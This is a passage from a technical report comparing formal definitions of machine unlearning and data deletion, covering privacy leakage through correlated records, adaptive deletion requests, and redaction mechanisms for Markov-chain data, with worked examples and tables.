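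If nobody reacts to the models, π can be retraining, so the definition includes the usual kind of guarantee. It also allows some procedures that the usual one rules out. For example, an operator could respond to every request by publishing the same untrained model, which is useless but can't reveal anything about a deleted record.

The definition limits how well an observer can tell which of two values the deleted record had. The observer's advantage, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, is at most √(2ε). Chourasia and Shah prove this by showing that under either value, the output is within a total variation distance of √(ε/2) of the same comparison variable, so the two outputs are at most twice that far apart. Later models give the observer no more information, because there is no hidden state and the record is no longer in the data. At ε = 0.1, an observer who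 starts at even odds can be right at most 72% of the time. For very large q, a tighter bound of about e^ε − 1 applies, which lowers that limit to 55%.

The guarantee means little unless ε is small, because the comparison runs in only one direction. If the deleted record is a yes or a no, π could choose the missing answer by coin toss and then simulate the whole history, including everyone's reactions. The choice would be right half the time, so π would produce every output with at least half the probability that the real system does. Any system, even one that publishes the deleted record, therefore satisfies the definition for such a record with ε = ln 2, or about 0.69.

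### Why the remaining records need protection

People can only react to a record through what the operator publishes about it while it is still in the data, so limiting that information limits the dependence. Suppose a method satisfies data deletion with parameter ε_dd when nobody reacts, and each of its models is differentially private, in the Rényi sense, with parameter ε_dp for the records still in the data. Chourasia and Shah prove that if people react to at most p published models, the method satisfies data deletion with

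ε = ε_dd + p·ε_dp.

The proof compares the actual history with one in which the replacement record was present from the start and everybody chooses requests by the same rule. The requests can differ between the two histories only because the published models differ, and each of the p models contributes at most ε_dp to that difference. For any fixed sequence of requests, ε_dd bounds the remaining difference between the histories.

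In the sums example, one record can change the total by at most 4, so Laplace noise of scale 8 gives the first release ε = 0.5. The noisy sum is negative 56% of the time if the third record is −1 and 44% of the time if it is 1. Suppose the owner of the third record leaves regardless of the noisy sum. The exact final sum is then 2 if the noisy sum was negative and −2 otherwise. An observer who initially considers −1 and 1 equally likely for the third record, and then sees a final sum of 2, can be only 56% sure that the record was −1.

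Gupta and colleagues' reduction also relies on differential privacy, but applies it to the algorithm's random choices. This hides which shard a record is in without hiding the record itself. The exact sum meets the reduction's conditions trivially because it involves no random choices.

The total grows with every model that people react to. With ε_dd = 0.1 and ε_dp = 0.05, it reaches 0.5 after eight models. At that point the bound √(2ε) equals 1 and no longer limits anything.

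Data deletion also requires some protection of the remaining records. Suppose one test on the initial model can distinguish two datasets that differ only in the target record, and another test on the unlearned model can distinguish two later datasets that also differ in one record. A requester can use the first test to infer the target record, then rewrite the rest of the data into one of the two later datasets, depending on the result. After the target is deleted, an observer can use the second test to infer which dataset the requester chose. If each test has an advantage above a, the observer's advantage is above a², and data deletion is impossible for any ε below a⁴/2. For a = 0.5, this threshold is only about 0.03, though the theorem's other bound rises to about 0.22 for very large q.

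Chourasia and Shah take this to mean that training and unlearning must both protect existing records. Strictly, the theorem rules out only the case where both leak. Over a long series of deletions the difference hardly matters, because people can later react to each unlearned model too. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, describe the resulting requirement as roughly privacy at all but one time step, and object that this rules out even exact sums.

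### Records correlated before collection

The data-deletion definition does not cover correlations that existed before the operator collected the data. As Cohen and colleagues note, the procedure π receives every initial record except the target, so it can use the relatives' records. Suppose the operator publishes nothing before a person's deletion and then publishes exactly how many of the three relatives have the trait. There was no earlier release for anyone to react to, and π can compute the same count, so the definition holds with ε = 0. Yet a count of 3 multiplies the odds that the deleted person had the trait by 729.

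A deleted record can influence requests only through the operator's releases, and the operator can add noise to those. Heredity connects the relatives' records outside the system, so adding noise to earlier models doesn't weaken that connection. Chourasia and Shah's method adds noise at every training step to protect the remaining records, so it does limit what the model published after the deletion reveals about the relatives. That limit comes from the method's differential privacy, not from its deletion guarantee.

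### Requests that trigger one another

Requests can also depend on each other directly. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) shows how this affects the choice of reference for a series of deletions. The usual reference is a fresh model trained without any of the records deleted so far. The distance to that reference grows with every request, so the operator must add more noise or use more computation over time.

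They compare each release with a *counterfactual trajectory* instead. Let G_r be the group of records that request r deletes, such as everything from one user. The trajectory is the run that would have happened if G_r had never been in the training data, with all earlier deletions processed exactly as they were. It differs from the actual run only in leaving out the current group, so the required noise depends on that group's size and stays bounded however many requests came before. Each deleted group gets its own certificate, but these certificates do not combine into a guarantee about all the deleted groups together.

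The comparison keeps everyone else's requests the same, so it shows what would have happened without G_r only if those requests would have arrived anyway. Benarroch and colleagues assume that the other requests have the same distribution whether or not G_r was ever in the data, and whatever it contained. They also assume that nobody reacts to the published models, which excludes Chourasia and Shah's attacks.

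The assumption fails if one user's departure makes a colleague leave, because the colleague's request would never have arrived in a world without the first user. The number of requests is public, so an observer can tell the two worlds apart with certainty without looking at any model, and the guarantee can't hold for any finite ε. The operator has to merge the two requests into one group and compare with a world in which neither person's records were ever in the data.

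Benarroch and colleagues tested their method on the digits in FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters labelled by writer. They trained a simple classifier on 279,306 images from 2,480 writers and then deleted 100 randomly chosen writers one after another, at ε = 0.5. Accuracy was 88.4% before the deletions. It averaged 81.0% with 5 corrective training steps per request and 87.4% with 51. Full retraining took 200 steps and reached 88.3%. The better of two classifiers trained with differential privacy reached 79.6%.

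They also measured what happens when an operator certifies dependent requests separately. The target was an artificial worst-case user with 16 copies of one mislabelled image. An attacker who knew all the other records inspected the final model and tried to tell whether the user's records had been deleted or had never been in the data. The table gives the strength of the attack as a level μ, where the two cases are as hard to distinguish as two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart. The certificate allowed a μ of up to 0.30, which corresponds to a 56% success rate when the two cases are equally likely.

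| Requests used to delete the user | Measured μ | Success rate at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 61% |
| 8 | 0.91 | 67% |

Each of the eight separate requests had a valid certificate, but the user as a whole did not have the promised protection. This failure is a worst case, since μ never exceeded 0.14 for an ordinary writer with 101 images. The experiment also gave the attacker less information than a real observer might have. The runs without the user included the same number of requests, which deleted nothing, so the attacker could learn only from the model, not from the number of requests.

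When dependent requests arrive at different times, the operator cannot merge them, but can certify them jointly against a run that excluded the whole group from the start. Joint certification requires more noise. If all requests are the same size and belong to one group, Benarroch and colleagues' formula implies that the standard deviation of the noise in the FEMNIST setting eventually becomes about 1.6 times as large with 51 corrective steps per request, and about 10.6 times as large with 5.

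Joint certification also requires the operator to know which requests belong together. This is easy when one user deletes several files or a company withdraws all its employees' records, but much harder when people request deletion because of something a model revealed about a stranger.

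## Do other formal definitions of deletion close the gap?

Some definitions close the gap, but they rule out exact statistics. To limit what an observer can infer about a deleted person from relatives' data, a definition has to limit what releases reveal about the relatives. An operator then can't publish the exact number of relatives who have a trait. Definitions that only require removing the effects of the deleted record allow the operator to publish that number, so an observer can still use it to make inferences about the deleted person.

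The table compares six definitions. "Retraining" here means training again from scratch on the retained data after each deletion, without adding noise for privacy.

| Definition | Comparison | What the observer sees | Does retraining meet it? | Does it limit inference from relatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion compliance | A history in which the person sent nothing | Everything other users receive, and the operator's memory after the deletion | No, if models reveal individual records | Yes |
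| Weak deletion compliance | A history in which the person deleted a different record | The model's answers before and after | No, if models reveal individual records | Only in models retrained after a deletion |
| Deletion as control | A replay of everyone else's messages | The operator's memory after the deletion | Yes | No |
| Undeleted safety | A simulation from the first release and the deleted values | All releases | For sums, but not for medians | Only what later releases add |
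| Private retroactivity | Histories one operation apart, and histories with the same surviving data | All releases | Only the consistency half | Yes |
| System-aware unlearning | Training on a subset fixed before the request | Everything the operator stores after the deletion | Yes | No |

### Leaving no trace

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, define *deletion compliance* through an interaction between an operator, a requester and an environment. The requester sends data to the operator and later asks it to delete all of them. The environment stands for everyone else, including anyone who wants to find out what the requester sent. In the comparison world, the requester stays silent throughout. The operator complies if, for every requester and every environment,

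(operator's memory, environment's view)_real ≈ (operator's memory, environment's view)_silent,

where ≈ means that the total variation distance is negligible. The memory is what the operator still stores after the deletion, and the view is everything the environment has received since the start.

Comparing the operator's memory catches traces outside the model. If an operator stores files side by side and erases one, the size of the gap reveals the size of the file. Comparing the environment's view has a bigger consequence, because that view includes any model the operator has already published. If that model reveals something about the requester's record, retraining cannot undo the disclosure.

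As in coupled-worlds privacy, the comparison removes one person's data and leaves everyone else's, so whatever the relatives' records imply is the same on both sides. But any relative may also ask for deletion, and the operator cannot know in advance who will. The guarantee must therefore hold with each relative as the requester, which means every release must look nearly the same with and without that relative's record.

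How much this helps the deleted person depends on the permitted distance, which *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) sets at a fixed ε. Changing one relative's trait replaces one record with another, which moves the distribution of a release by at most 2ε. In the example of the three relatives, one can pair families in which the secret is true with families in which it is false so that they differ in 2.4 of the relatives' traits on average. Those differences move the distribution by at most 4.8ε, and the deleted person's own record adds at most 2ε. With ε = 0.01, an observer who starts at even odds can therefore guess the secret correctly at most 53.4% of the time. This calculation is original to this report. It bounds only the total variation distance, so rare releases could still give the secret away.

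Garg and colleagues exclude some dependencies that users create themselves. Suppose a service gives each user a pseudonym computed from the user's real name. Someone registers, receives a pseudonym, opens a second account under it and then deletes the first account. The second account still encodes the real name, but the operator cannot know that. The definition avoids such cases by assuming that the requester sends nothing to the environment and deletes everything it sent to the operator. Under that rule, the woman who entered her siblings' details in a genealogy service would have to delete all four records. The rule does not affect siblings who entered their own details, because their data are correlated through heredity and not through messages.

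### Hiding which record left

Gao and colleagues also propose a weaker definition, which does not require hiding that a deletion took place. The environment chooses two records, and the requester submits both and later deletes one. The operator satisfies *weak deletion compliance* if no efficient environment has an advantage above ε in identifying which record the requester deleted.

Their attacks show why retraining fails this test. In one, they trained simple language models that store the probabilities of three-word sequences, using 42,068 passages of text. Deleting a passage changes the probabilities of the sequences it contained. An attacker who compares the models before and after the deletion can pick out those sequences and chain them together. The attack recovered the whole deleted passage, in the right order, in 97.3% of 1,000 trials. The model after the deletion would have revealed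 far less alone.

Another attack estimates a number in a deleted record, such as a house price, when the attacker knows the rest of the record. A model usually fits a record slightly better while that record is in its training data, so deletion moves the prediction away from the true value. The attacker extrapolates in the opposite direction:

estimate = before + λ·(before − after).

If the prediction falls from 20.0 to 19.8, λ = 17.5 gives an estimate of 23.5. With the best λ for each of two datasets, the attack's average error was about 70% lower than the better model's.

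If the operator retrains, weak compliance also protects the relatives. The remaining records differ between the two worlds, so the retrained model must have nearly the same distribution in both. In the family example, its distributions for the two values of the secret are at most 2.4ε apart.

The definition does not protect against an operator that never retrains. Such an operator can publish the exact count of relatives with the trait once and ignore every deletion request. Its output is the same in both worlds, so it satisfies weak compliance with ε = 0.

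### Control instead of confidentiality

*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that Garg and colleagues' definition is too strict for services that exist to share information. If Alice posts on a public bulletin board, other people read her messages, and what they have seen cannot match a world in which she never posted. The paper's alternative, *deletion as control*, lets the operator use and publish her data freely until she asks for deletion, and restricts only what the operator stores and does afterwards.

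The comparison world is a replay. One takes all the messages that other people sent to the operator in the real world, up to Alice's deletion, and sends them to a fresh copy of the operator, without Alice. A simulator chooses the copy's random numbers. The definition has two conditions:

- The copy's random numbers must have nearly the same distribution as the real ones, to within (ε, δ).
- The copy must end with the same memory as the real operator, with probability at least 1 − δ.

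In other words, the operator's memory must have a plausible explanation in which Alice plays no part.

An operator can meet these conditions without doing anything when a request arrives. Suppose its memory starts as a secret random string of bits, and for each message it flips the bits wherever the message has a 1. A different, equally likely starting string would have led to the same final memory without Alice's messages. The definition therefore holds with ε = δ = 0.

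The replay repeats other people's messages unchanged, even if they depend on Alice. If Bob copied her posts and published them under his own name, the operator may keep his copies. It may also keep the letter in a recipient's mailbox. If members of a patients' association left after a model exposed one of them, their requests are also part of the replay, so the definition does not cover what their departure reveals.

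The replay includes the relatives' records for the same reason, so an operator can erase a person's record, publish the exact count of relatives with the trait, and still satisfy the definition perfectly.

Retraining satisfies deletion as control if what the operator stores depends only on the current data, not on the order in which records were added and removed. Training once with differential privacy, erasing the dataset and ignoring every later request also satisfies it. If everyone in the dataset asked for deletion, retraining would give a useless model, while the private model could stay as accurate as before. Cohen, Smith and colleagues accept this outcome because no single person affects the private model much, though they note that the group may have no meaningful protection.

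They also acknowledge that a violation of their definition does not correspond to any explicit attack. For correlated data, it is more troubling that an operator satisfying the definition may still be open to every attack that relies on other people's records.

### Protecting the people who stay

Deletion can also reveal data about people who never asked for deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues give the example of ten people with the value 0, twelve with the value 1, and one person whose value w is either 1/4 or 3/4. The median of the 23 values is 1. If someone with a 1 asks for deletion, 22 values remain and the median, taken as the lower of the two middle values, becomes w, so an operator that retrains exactly must publish w.

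The exact median reveals somebody's value even when nobody deletes anything, so the problem could come from the median itself. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that an algorithm can perform once with differential privacy but cannot keep performing safely as people leave. The data contain ordinary and blank records. A fixed list of counting questions about the ordinary records is divided into batches, and the number of blank records determines which batch the algorithm must answer.

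Each release answers one batch of questions, with enough noise to be differentially private on its own. But an attacker who controls the blank records can delete some of them to get the next batch of answers, and repeat this until all the questions are answered. A known method then reconstructs almost all the ordinary records from these approximate answers.

Moving to the next batch takes 3k deletions, where k is the margin of error the algorithm needs to count the blank records privately. With k = 10 and five batches, the attacker needs 150 blank records. In the theorem, the required number grows with the size of the dataset, but as slowly as one likes. This version uses a δ that shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. That is weaker than the usual standard, but it still prevents a single release from exposing even 1% of the records. With the usual tiny δ, the attacker needs more records.

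The proof shows that any algorithm that keeps answering the current batch accurately causes the leak, whether or not it retrains. The only way to protect the remaining people is therefore to stop performing the task.

A less contrived attack targets *k-means clustering*, which sorts points into groups and publishes the average of each. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues simulated it with two groups of points on a line. Deleting a point from one group shifts that group's average, which can make a point in the other group switch groups. If exactly one point switches, the attacker can calculate its value from the change in the averages. This happened several times during the attack.

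Their remedy, *undeleted safety*, requires that later releases add nothing about the remaining people. If D is the initial data and y₁, …, y_k are the deleted values, there must be a simulator Sim such that

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, y_k)).

The simulator receives only the first release and the deleted values, and must reproduce the whole series. It can do this for an exact sum by subtracting each deleted value from the previous total, but not for the median, because neither 1 nor the deleted value contains any information about w. Stronger versions of the definition cover attackers who choose whom to delete as they go.

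By design, the definition allows whatever the first release reveals, and it gives the simulator the deleted values. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues argue that people should be free to delete their data even when doing so exposes them. An operator may therefore publish how many of the four family members have the trait, then publish the count for the remaining three after one is deleted. The difference between the two counts shows whether the deleted person has the trait. But if the operator published nothing before the deletion, publishing the count for the three relatives violates the definition, because the simulator has nothing to calculate it from.

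If the operator adds noise to the first total and then subtracts each deleted value without adding more noise, the people who stay keep the differential privacy of the first release, however many others leave. The earlier limit of e^(3ε) for the three relatives still applies for an observer who sees only the total after the deletion. But the totals before and after a deletion contain the same noise, so anyone who sees both can subtract one from the other and learn the deleted value exactly.

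### Should a definition allow exact sums?

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues object that all the stricter definitions they know of forbid exact sums and bulletin boards. Deletion compliance forbids them because other people see a total or a message that depends on Alice. Weak compliance forbids them because the remaining total or message shows which record she deleted.

Chourasia and Shah's definition, which compares each release with a variable generated without the deleted record, fails on bulletin boards when deletion requests depend on what the messages say. Suppose a requester deletes Alice's message, then deletes Bob's if Alice mentioned him or Charlie's if she did not. The remaining posts show whether Alice mentioned Bob, so no variable generated without her message can reproduce them.

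The objection is convincing for bulletin boards, where people post to be read, but weaker for sums over correlated records. The number of relatives who have a trait is an exact sum, so a definition that allows exact sums on every dataset must also allow observers to infer the deleted person's trait from that count. The definition could allow exact sums only on datasets where a few records reveal little about anyone else, but then it would have to specify which correlations to consider.

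### Consistency and leakage

Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* that retraining solves a data maintenance problem rather than a privacy problem. They therefore set two separate requirements for an operator that adds and deletes records over T steps and publishes an answer at each step.

The first requirement is consistency, which they call *retroactivity*. If two histories leave the same surviving data from step i onwards, the series of answers from then on must have the same distribution in both. Retraining with fresh randomness at every step achieves this. The second requirement limits leakage. If two histories differ in a single addition or deletion, the distributions of the complete series of answers must be within (ε, δ) of each other. Exact retraining generally fails this, since the answers before and after a deletion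 can reveal the deleted record.

It matters that both requirements cover a whole series of releases. An operator could publish a random string of bits and then, when someone deletes a record x, publish the same string with its bits flipped wherever x has a 1. Each release is completely random on its own, but comparing the two reveals x. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues use this example against definitions that check one release at a time, including Chourasia and Shah's.

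The leakage requirement limits inference from the relatives. Under Kaplan and colleagues' definition, changing a record's value counts as two operations, because it removes one addition and inserts another. Changing all three relatives' traits therefore takes six operations, so with δ = 0 the odds can shift by a factor of at most e^(6ε). This limit holds for an observer who sees only the releases after the deletion, since consistency removes every effect of the deleted record from them. For an observer who also saw the earlier releases, the deleted person's own addition and deletion contribute four more operations, and the limit is e^(10ε).

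At ε = 0.1, an observer who starts out 50% sure can become at most 65% sure in the first case and 73% sure in the second, however many models the operator publishes. By contrast, publishing ten models that each have ε = 0.1 for every record allowed an observer to become 91% sure.

For counts, consistency does not weaken privacy. A standard method generates one piece of noise for each time step, each pair of steps, each block of four, and so on. Each published count includes the noise from the few blocks that together cover the time so far. With 1,024 releases and a total ε of 1, each release contains at most 11 pieces of noise, each of scale 22, and has a typical error of about 100. With separate noise for every release, the typical error would be about 1,450. The answers are consistent because the noise does not depend on the data.

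Requiring consistency reduces accuracy for some tasks. When counting the distinct values in a dataset, private algorithms that need not be consistent can be more accurate on easy histories, such as those without deletions, than on difficult ones. But a difficult history can leave the same data as an easy one, and consistency then requires the same distribution of answers for both. Kaplan and colleagues prove that any private and consistent algorithm must have the large worst-case error even on the easiest histories.

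### A smaller dataset as the reference

Lu and colleagues instead relax the usual certificate. They argue that it protects against an observer who knows all the retained data, which is unrealistic if the operator has discarded most of them. Their observer obtains only what the operator stores after the deletion. Let I(S, U) be that stored state, including the model, any records and any statistics, after training on S and deleting U. A method provides *system-aware unlearning* if for every S there is a subset S′ ⊆ S such that, for every U ⊆ S and every set F of stored states,

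Pr[I(S, U) ∈ F] ≤ e^ε · Pr[I(S′∖U, ∅) ∈ F] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The subset S′ has to be the same for every possible request. If S′ is the whole of S, the reference is ordinary retraining.

The benefit of this definition is efficiency. A *support vector machine* separates two classes with the widest possible margin, and only the records closest to the boundary affect the result. If S′ consists of those records, the operator can discard the rest and need not do anything when the owners of the discarded records ask for deletion. Lu and colleagues cite a result showing that, under the usual definition, exact unlearning for linear classifiers requires storing the entire dataset.

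Their Theorem 2.4 is meant to show that the smaller reference does not weaken privacy. It uses *mutual information*, written MI(X; Y), which is the average amount, in bits, that learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. The theorem states that, however the data and the deletion request arise,

MI(U; S′∖U) ≤ MI(U; S∖U),

so the subset the operator keeps shares no more information with the deleted data than the full retained data do. The proof divides the retained data into the records inside S′ and those outside it, and applies the chain rule for mutual information:

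MI(U; S∖U) = MI(U; S′∖U) + MI(U; (S∖S′)∖U | S′∖U).

The last term cannot be negative, and the inequality appears to follow.

### What the choice of subset reveals

The proof has a gap. The equation is correct for someone who knows which retained records belong to S′, but the retained data alone do not contain that information. Although S′ cannot depend on the request, it can depend on everything in S, including the contents of the deleted record, so the choice of S′ can reveal those contents.

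Suppose record 1 is a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the observer already knows the contents of records 2 and 3. The operator keeps record 2 if the secret is 0 and record 3 if it is 1. After record 1 is deleted, the full retained data are records 2 and 3 in both cases, so they share no information with the secret. The subset the operator keeps reveals the secret, so it shares one bit with it. The left side of the inequality is therefore 1 and the right side is 0.

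A support vector machine can leak in the same way. In one example, a negative record lies at 3 on a line, a positive record at 7, and a record whose class is secret at 5.

| | Secret class is negative | Secret class is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Records closest to the boundary | 5 and 7 | 3 and 5 |
| Stored after deleting the record at 5 | 7 (positive) | 3 (negative) |
| Prediction of the system-aware model | Always positive | Always negative |
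| Boundary after full retraining | 5 | 5 |

The method meets the system-aware definition with ε = δ = 0, yet anyone who knows the other two records can learn the deleted class with one query to the model. Full retraining reveals nothing. The secret and the retained records are uncorrelated in the original data, so the selection alone causes the leak. Both counterexamples are original, and they concern the version of the theorem in the 2025 conference proceedings.

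The inequality does hold if, for someone who already has the retained data, knowing which of them the operator kept would say nothing more about the deleted records. That is the case when the operator decides by tossing a coin for each record. More generally, let K be a list that marks each retained record as kept or discarded. Then

MI(U; S′∖U) ≤ MI(U; S∖U) + MI(U; K | S∖U),

so the extra leakage is at most what K adds to the retained data. In the example with three records, that is one bit.

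Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only that the subset reveals no more than the full retained data, which include the relatives' records. A small random subset can reveal less. If the operator keeps each record with probability 0.1, there is a 73% chance that it keeps none of the three relatives' records, in which case the stored data reveal nothing about the deleted person's trait. But the definition does not require a small subset, and an operator that keeps everything may still publish the relatives' exact count.

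## How many other records must be withheld to hide a deleted one?

The number depends on how strongly the other records are related to the deleted one and how much leakage the operator will accept. If the relation weakens with distance along a sequence, withholding a few neighbouring records can be enough. The relation may not weaken among the records of close relatives, so the operator may have to withhold nearly all of them.

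In *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*, Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026) find the exact minimum number of other records that must be withheld for a simple kind of sequence. They argue that forgetting a record should include limiting what the remaining records reveal about it. Their operator can only *redact*, meaning it either releases each remaining record unchanged or replaces it with a blank. Redaction keeps every released record accurate, unlike the noise-based methods for Markov chains, which make published figures inaccurate.

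### A window around the deleted record

The data are a Markov chain of yes-or-no records X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ, whose probabilities everyone knows. The owner of X₀ has asked for its deletion. Let Y be what the operator publishes about the other n records, including the blanks. The leakage is

max ln( Pr[Y = y | X₀ = a] / Pr[Y = y | X₀ = b] ),

where the maximum runs over every possible publication y and all values a and b of the deleted record. This is the measure used in inferential privacy, and it must stay within a limit ε. The *utility* is the average share of the n records that the operator releases.

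Massny and colleagues study *local* rules, where the decision to withhold a record depends only on that record's value and possibly some randomness. People could apply such a rule separately to their own records, and nobody would need to look at the deleted record.

Suppose a phone records each night whether its owner slept at home, and neighbouring nights differ with probability 0.1. The record t nights after the deleted one matches it with probability (1 + 0.8^t)/2. The influence of the deleted record on it, measured as the full log ratio, is therefore

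ln[(1 + 0.8^t) / (1 − 0.8^t)].

| Nights after the deleted record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

A local rule can never release a value whose influence exceeds the limit, because whenever it did, the observer's odds would shift by too much. But once the operator has released one record, the later ones reveal nothing more about the deleted night, since they depend on it only through the released record. Limiting leakage to 1 therefore means withholding three further records and releasing everything from the fourth onwards. A limit of 0.5 means withholding six, and a limit of 0.1 means withholding 13. An observer who starts at even odds can become at most 73% sure under a limit of 1, 62% under 0.5 and 52% under 0.1. All figures for this chain are original calculations.

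The number of records withheld does not grow with the length of the chain. It also stays the same if the owner deletes every night up to and including X₀, because the later nights depend on that history only through X₀.

If the deleted night is in the middle of the sequence, the leakages from the two sides add up. Keeping the total within 1 requires withholding 11 other records, five on one side and six on the other. If fewer than eight nights come before the deleted one, it takes fewer records to withhold all of those and three of the later ones.

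Several deletions can force the operator to withhold much of the data. Maßny, Bitar and colleagues (2025), in *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect*, suggest designing a redaction for each deleted record separately, then applying the strictest of these at each position. A record in the middle of a long chain is then released only if none of 12 positions, including its own, has a deletion request. If a random 5% of records have requests, the operator withholds about 46% of the data.

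### When one value reveals more than the other

A fixed window is the best local rule for the phone data because "home" and "away" are equally revealing. Massny and colleagues' main example is a chain in which a 0 becomes a 1 with probability 0.01 and a 1 becomes a 0 with probability 0.8. The chain could represent a migraine diary, where 1 marks a day with an attack and attacks occur on about 1.2% of days. Suppose the patient deletes one day, ten more days follow, and the limit is 0.5.

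If the next day is free of attacks, its influence is 0.21, so the operator can show it. If the patient has an attack that day, the influence is 3.0, because an attack is 20 times as likely after a day with an attack as after a day without one. The operator must then withhold the record. But if the operator withheld only attacks, every blank would reveal one, so the operator must also withhold some attack-free days at random.

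The 2025 paper builds its *three-region mechanism* on this idea. It sorts the records by comparing their influence with the limit:

- In the large-leakage region, both values exceed the limit, and the operator withholds every record.
- In the middle region, only one value exceeds it. The operator withholds that value always and the other value sometimes.
- In the small-leakage region, neither value exceeds it, and the operator releases every record.

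In the diary, the first two days after the deleted one are in the middle region, all later days are in the small-leakage region, and the large-leakage region is empty. For the phone data, the middle region is empty, so the three-region mechanism is no better than a fixed window.

Maßny and colleagues illustrate the gain with two records, the first of which is deleted. A 0 is followed by a 1 with probability 0.25, and a 1 by a 0 with probability 0.5. A limit of 0.5 lets the odds that the deleted record was a 1 shift by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. A rule that ignores the values has to withhold the second record every time, because seeing a 1 would double those odds. The mechanism withholds every 1 and an eighth of the 0s. A withheld record then shifts the odds by a factor of 1.64, and the operator can release the record 58% of the time.

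### A leakage budget

The 2025 mechanism is not optimal because it always stops withholding at the edge of the middle region. Massny and colleagues find the best local rule by giving each record t a *leakage budget* ε_t, which limits how much record t and all later records together may reveal about record t − 1. The first budget, ε₁, is the overall limit.

Suppose the operator withholds every attack on day t and a share q_t of the attack-free days. A blank then leaves the observer unsure what happened on day t. Later days can reveal more about day t than they could about the day before it, because day t is itself only partial evidence about that earlier day. For the diary, the largest budget that day t could pass on is

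γ(ε_t) = ln[(0.99·e^(ε_t) − 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.01·e^(ε_t))].

The operator can pass on all of it only by withholding every attack-free day too. With a smaller share, the next budget is

ε_{t+1} = γ(ε_t) − ln(1/q_t).

The operator must therefore choose between releasing more now and having a larger budget later. When the budget reaches ln 20 (about 3.0), it covers the full influence of one day on the next, and the operator can release everything from then on.

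This is a decision problem that one can solve backwards from the last record. If V_t(ε_t) is the largest number of records that the operator can expect to release from day t onwards, then

V_t(ε_t) = max [ probability of releasing day t + V_{t+1}(ε_{t+1}) ],

where the maximum is over all the budgets that day t could pass on. The table gives the solution for the diary, which is an original calculation from these formulas.

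| Day | Budget | Most it could pass on | Passed on | Attacks withheld | Attack-free days withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.51 | 1.28 | All | 79% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 2.82 | 2.18 | All | 53% |
| 3 | 2.18 | 4.27 | 3.00 | All | 28% |
| 4 onwards | 3.00 or more | No limit | No limit | None | None |

Under the best rule, the operator withholds 1.62 of the ten days on average, for a utility of about 0.838. It still withholds some records on day 3, although that day is in the small-leakage region, because this allows it to release more on the first two days. If the operator must always release day 3 and use a single probability for the first two days, as in one version of the 2025 mechanism, it must withhold about 93% of the attack-free days among those two. It then withholds 1.87 days on average, compared with two for a fixed window.

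Utility counts every released record equally, which may not suit an analyst. The best rule releases no attacks from the first three days, and attacks are probably what a migraine researcher wants to study. Estimates of attack frequency based on the released days would be too low unless corrected for this.

### Redaction without any leakage

Local rules must withhold every correlated record to achieve zero leakage. A rule that also uses the deleted record can withhold far fewer. *Mechanisms for Hiding Sensitive Genotypes with Information-Theoretic Privacy* (Ye, Cho and El Rouayheb, 2020) develops such a rule for people who want to share a genome while hiding the positions linked to a disease. Blanking only those positions does not work, because nearby positions are correlated with them and standard software can fill in the gaps.

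Their rule goes through the positions one at a time. Let s be the true value of the hidden positions, x the value at the current position and y what the operator has published so far. The operator releases x with probability

min_u Pr[x | u, y] / Pr[x | s, y],

where u runs over all possible values of the hidden positions. The overall probability of releasing x is then the same whatever the hidden value is, so the observer learns nothing from either a released value or a blank.

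In the phone data, the night after the deleted one matches it with probability 0.9. The operator always releases this next record if it differs from the deleted one, and releases it with probability 1/9 if it matches. A released match and a released mismatch then each have an overall probability of 0.1, so a released "home" is equally likely after a night at home or a night away. If the operator releases the record, they can also release all later ones. Otherwise, the same probabilities apply to the next night. Each record considered therefore has a one-in-five chance of ending the withholding, and the operator withholds an average of four records besides the deleted one, however long the chain is.

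Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Privacy and Strong Stationary Times for Markovian Sources*, prove that this average stays bounded for every finite Markov chain that can reach all its states and does not cycle through them in a fixed pattern. They also prove that no redaction rule with zero leakage can withhold fewer records on average. They connect the result to card shuffling. If someone keeps moving the top card of a deck to a random place, the deck is perfectly mixed once the original bottom card has reached the top and gone back in, so its order carries no information about the original order. Releasing a chain's records from such a moment onwards can hide its starting point, but only if the time taken to reach that moment is also independent of the starting point.

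The table compares the rules when ten records follow the deleted one. All but the first column of figures are original calculations.

| Rule | Leakage limit | Withheld, phone data | Withheld, migraine diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Three regions, one probability | 0.5 | 6 | 1.87 |
| Best local rule | 0.5 | 6 | 1.62 |
| Rule that uses the deleted record | 0 | 3.6 | 0.23 |

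The rule that uses the deleted record withholds the fewest records and leaks nothing. In the diary, the deleted day was nearly always attack-free, and whenever it was, this rule can release an attack. The best local rule, by contrast, withholds every attack on the first three days.

Withholding fewer records this way carries a risk that the zero-leakage guarantee does not cover. In the phone data, the rule withholds a record only if it matches the deleted one, so anyone who learns the value of one withheld record from another source, such as a model published before the deletion, knows the deleted value with certainty. With a fixed window, learning the nearest record would make an observer only 90% sure, because the operator would have withheld that record whatever its value. The operator also has to apply the rule before erasing the deleted record.

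### Genomes and relatives

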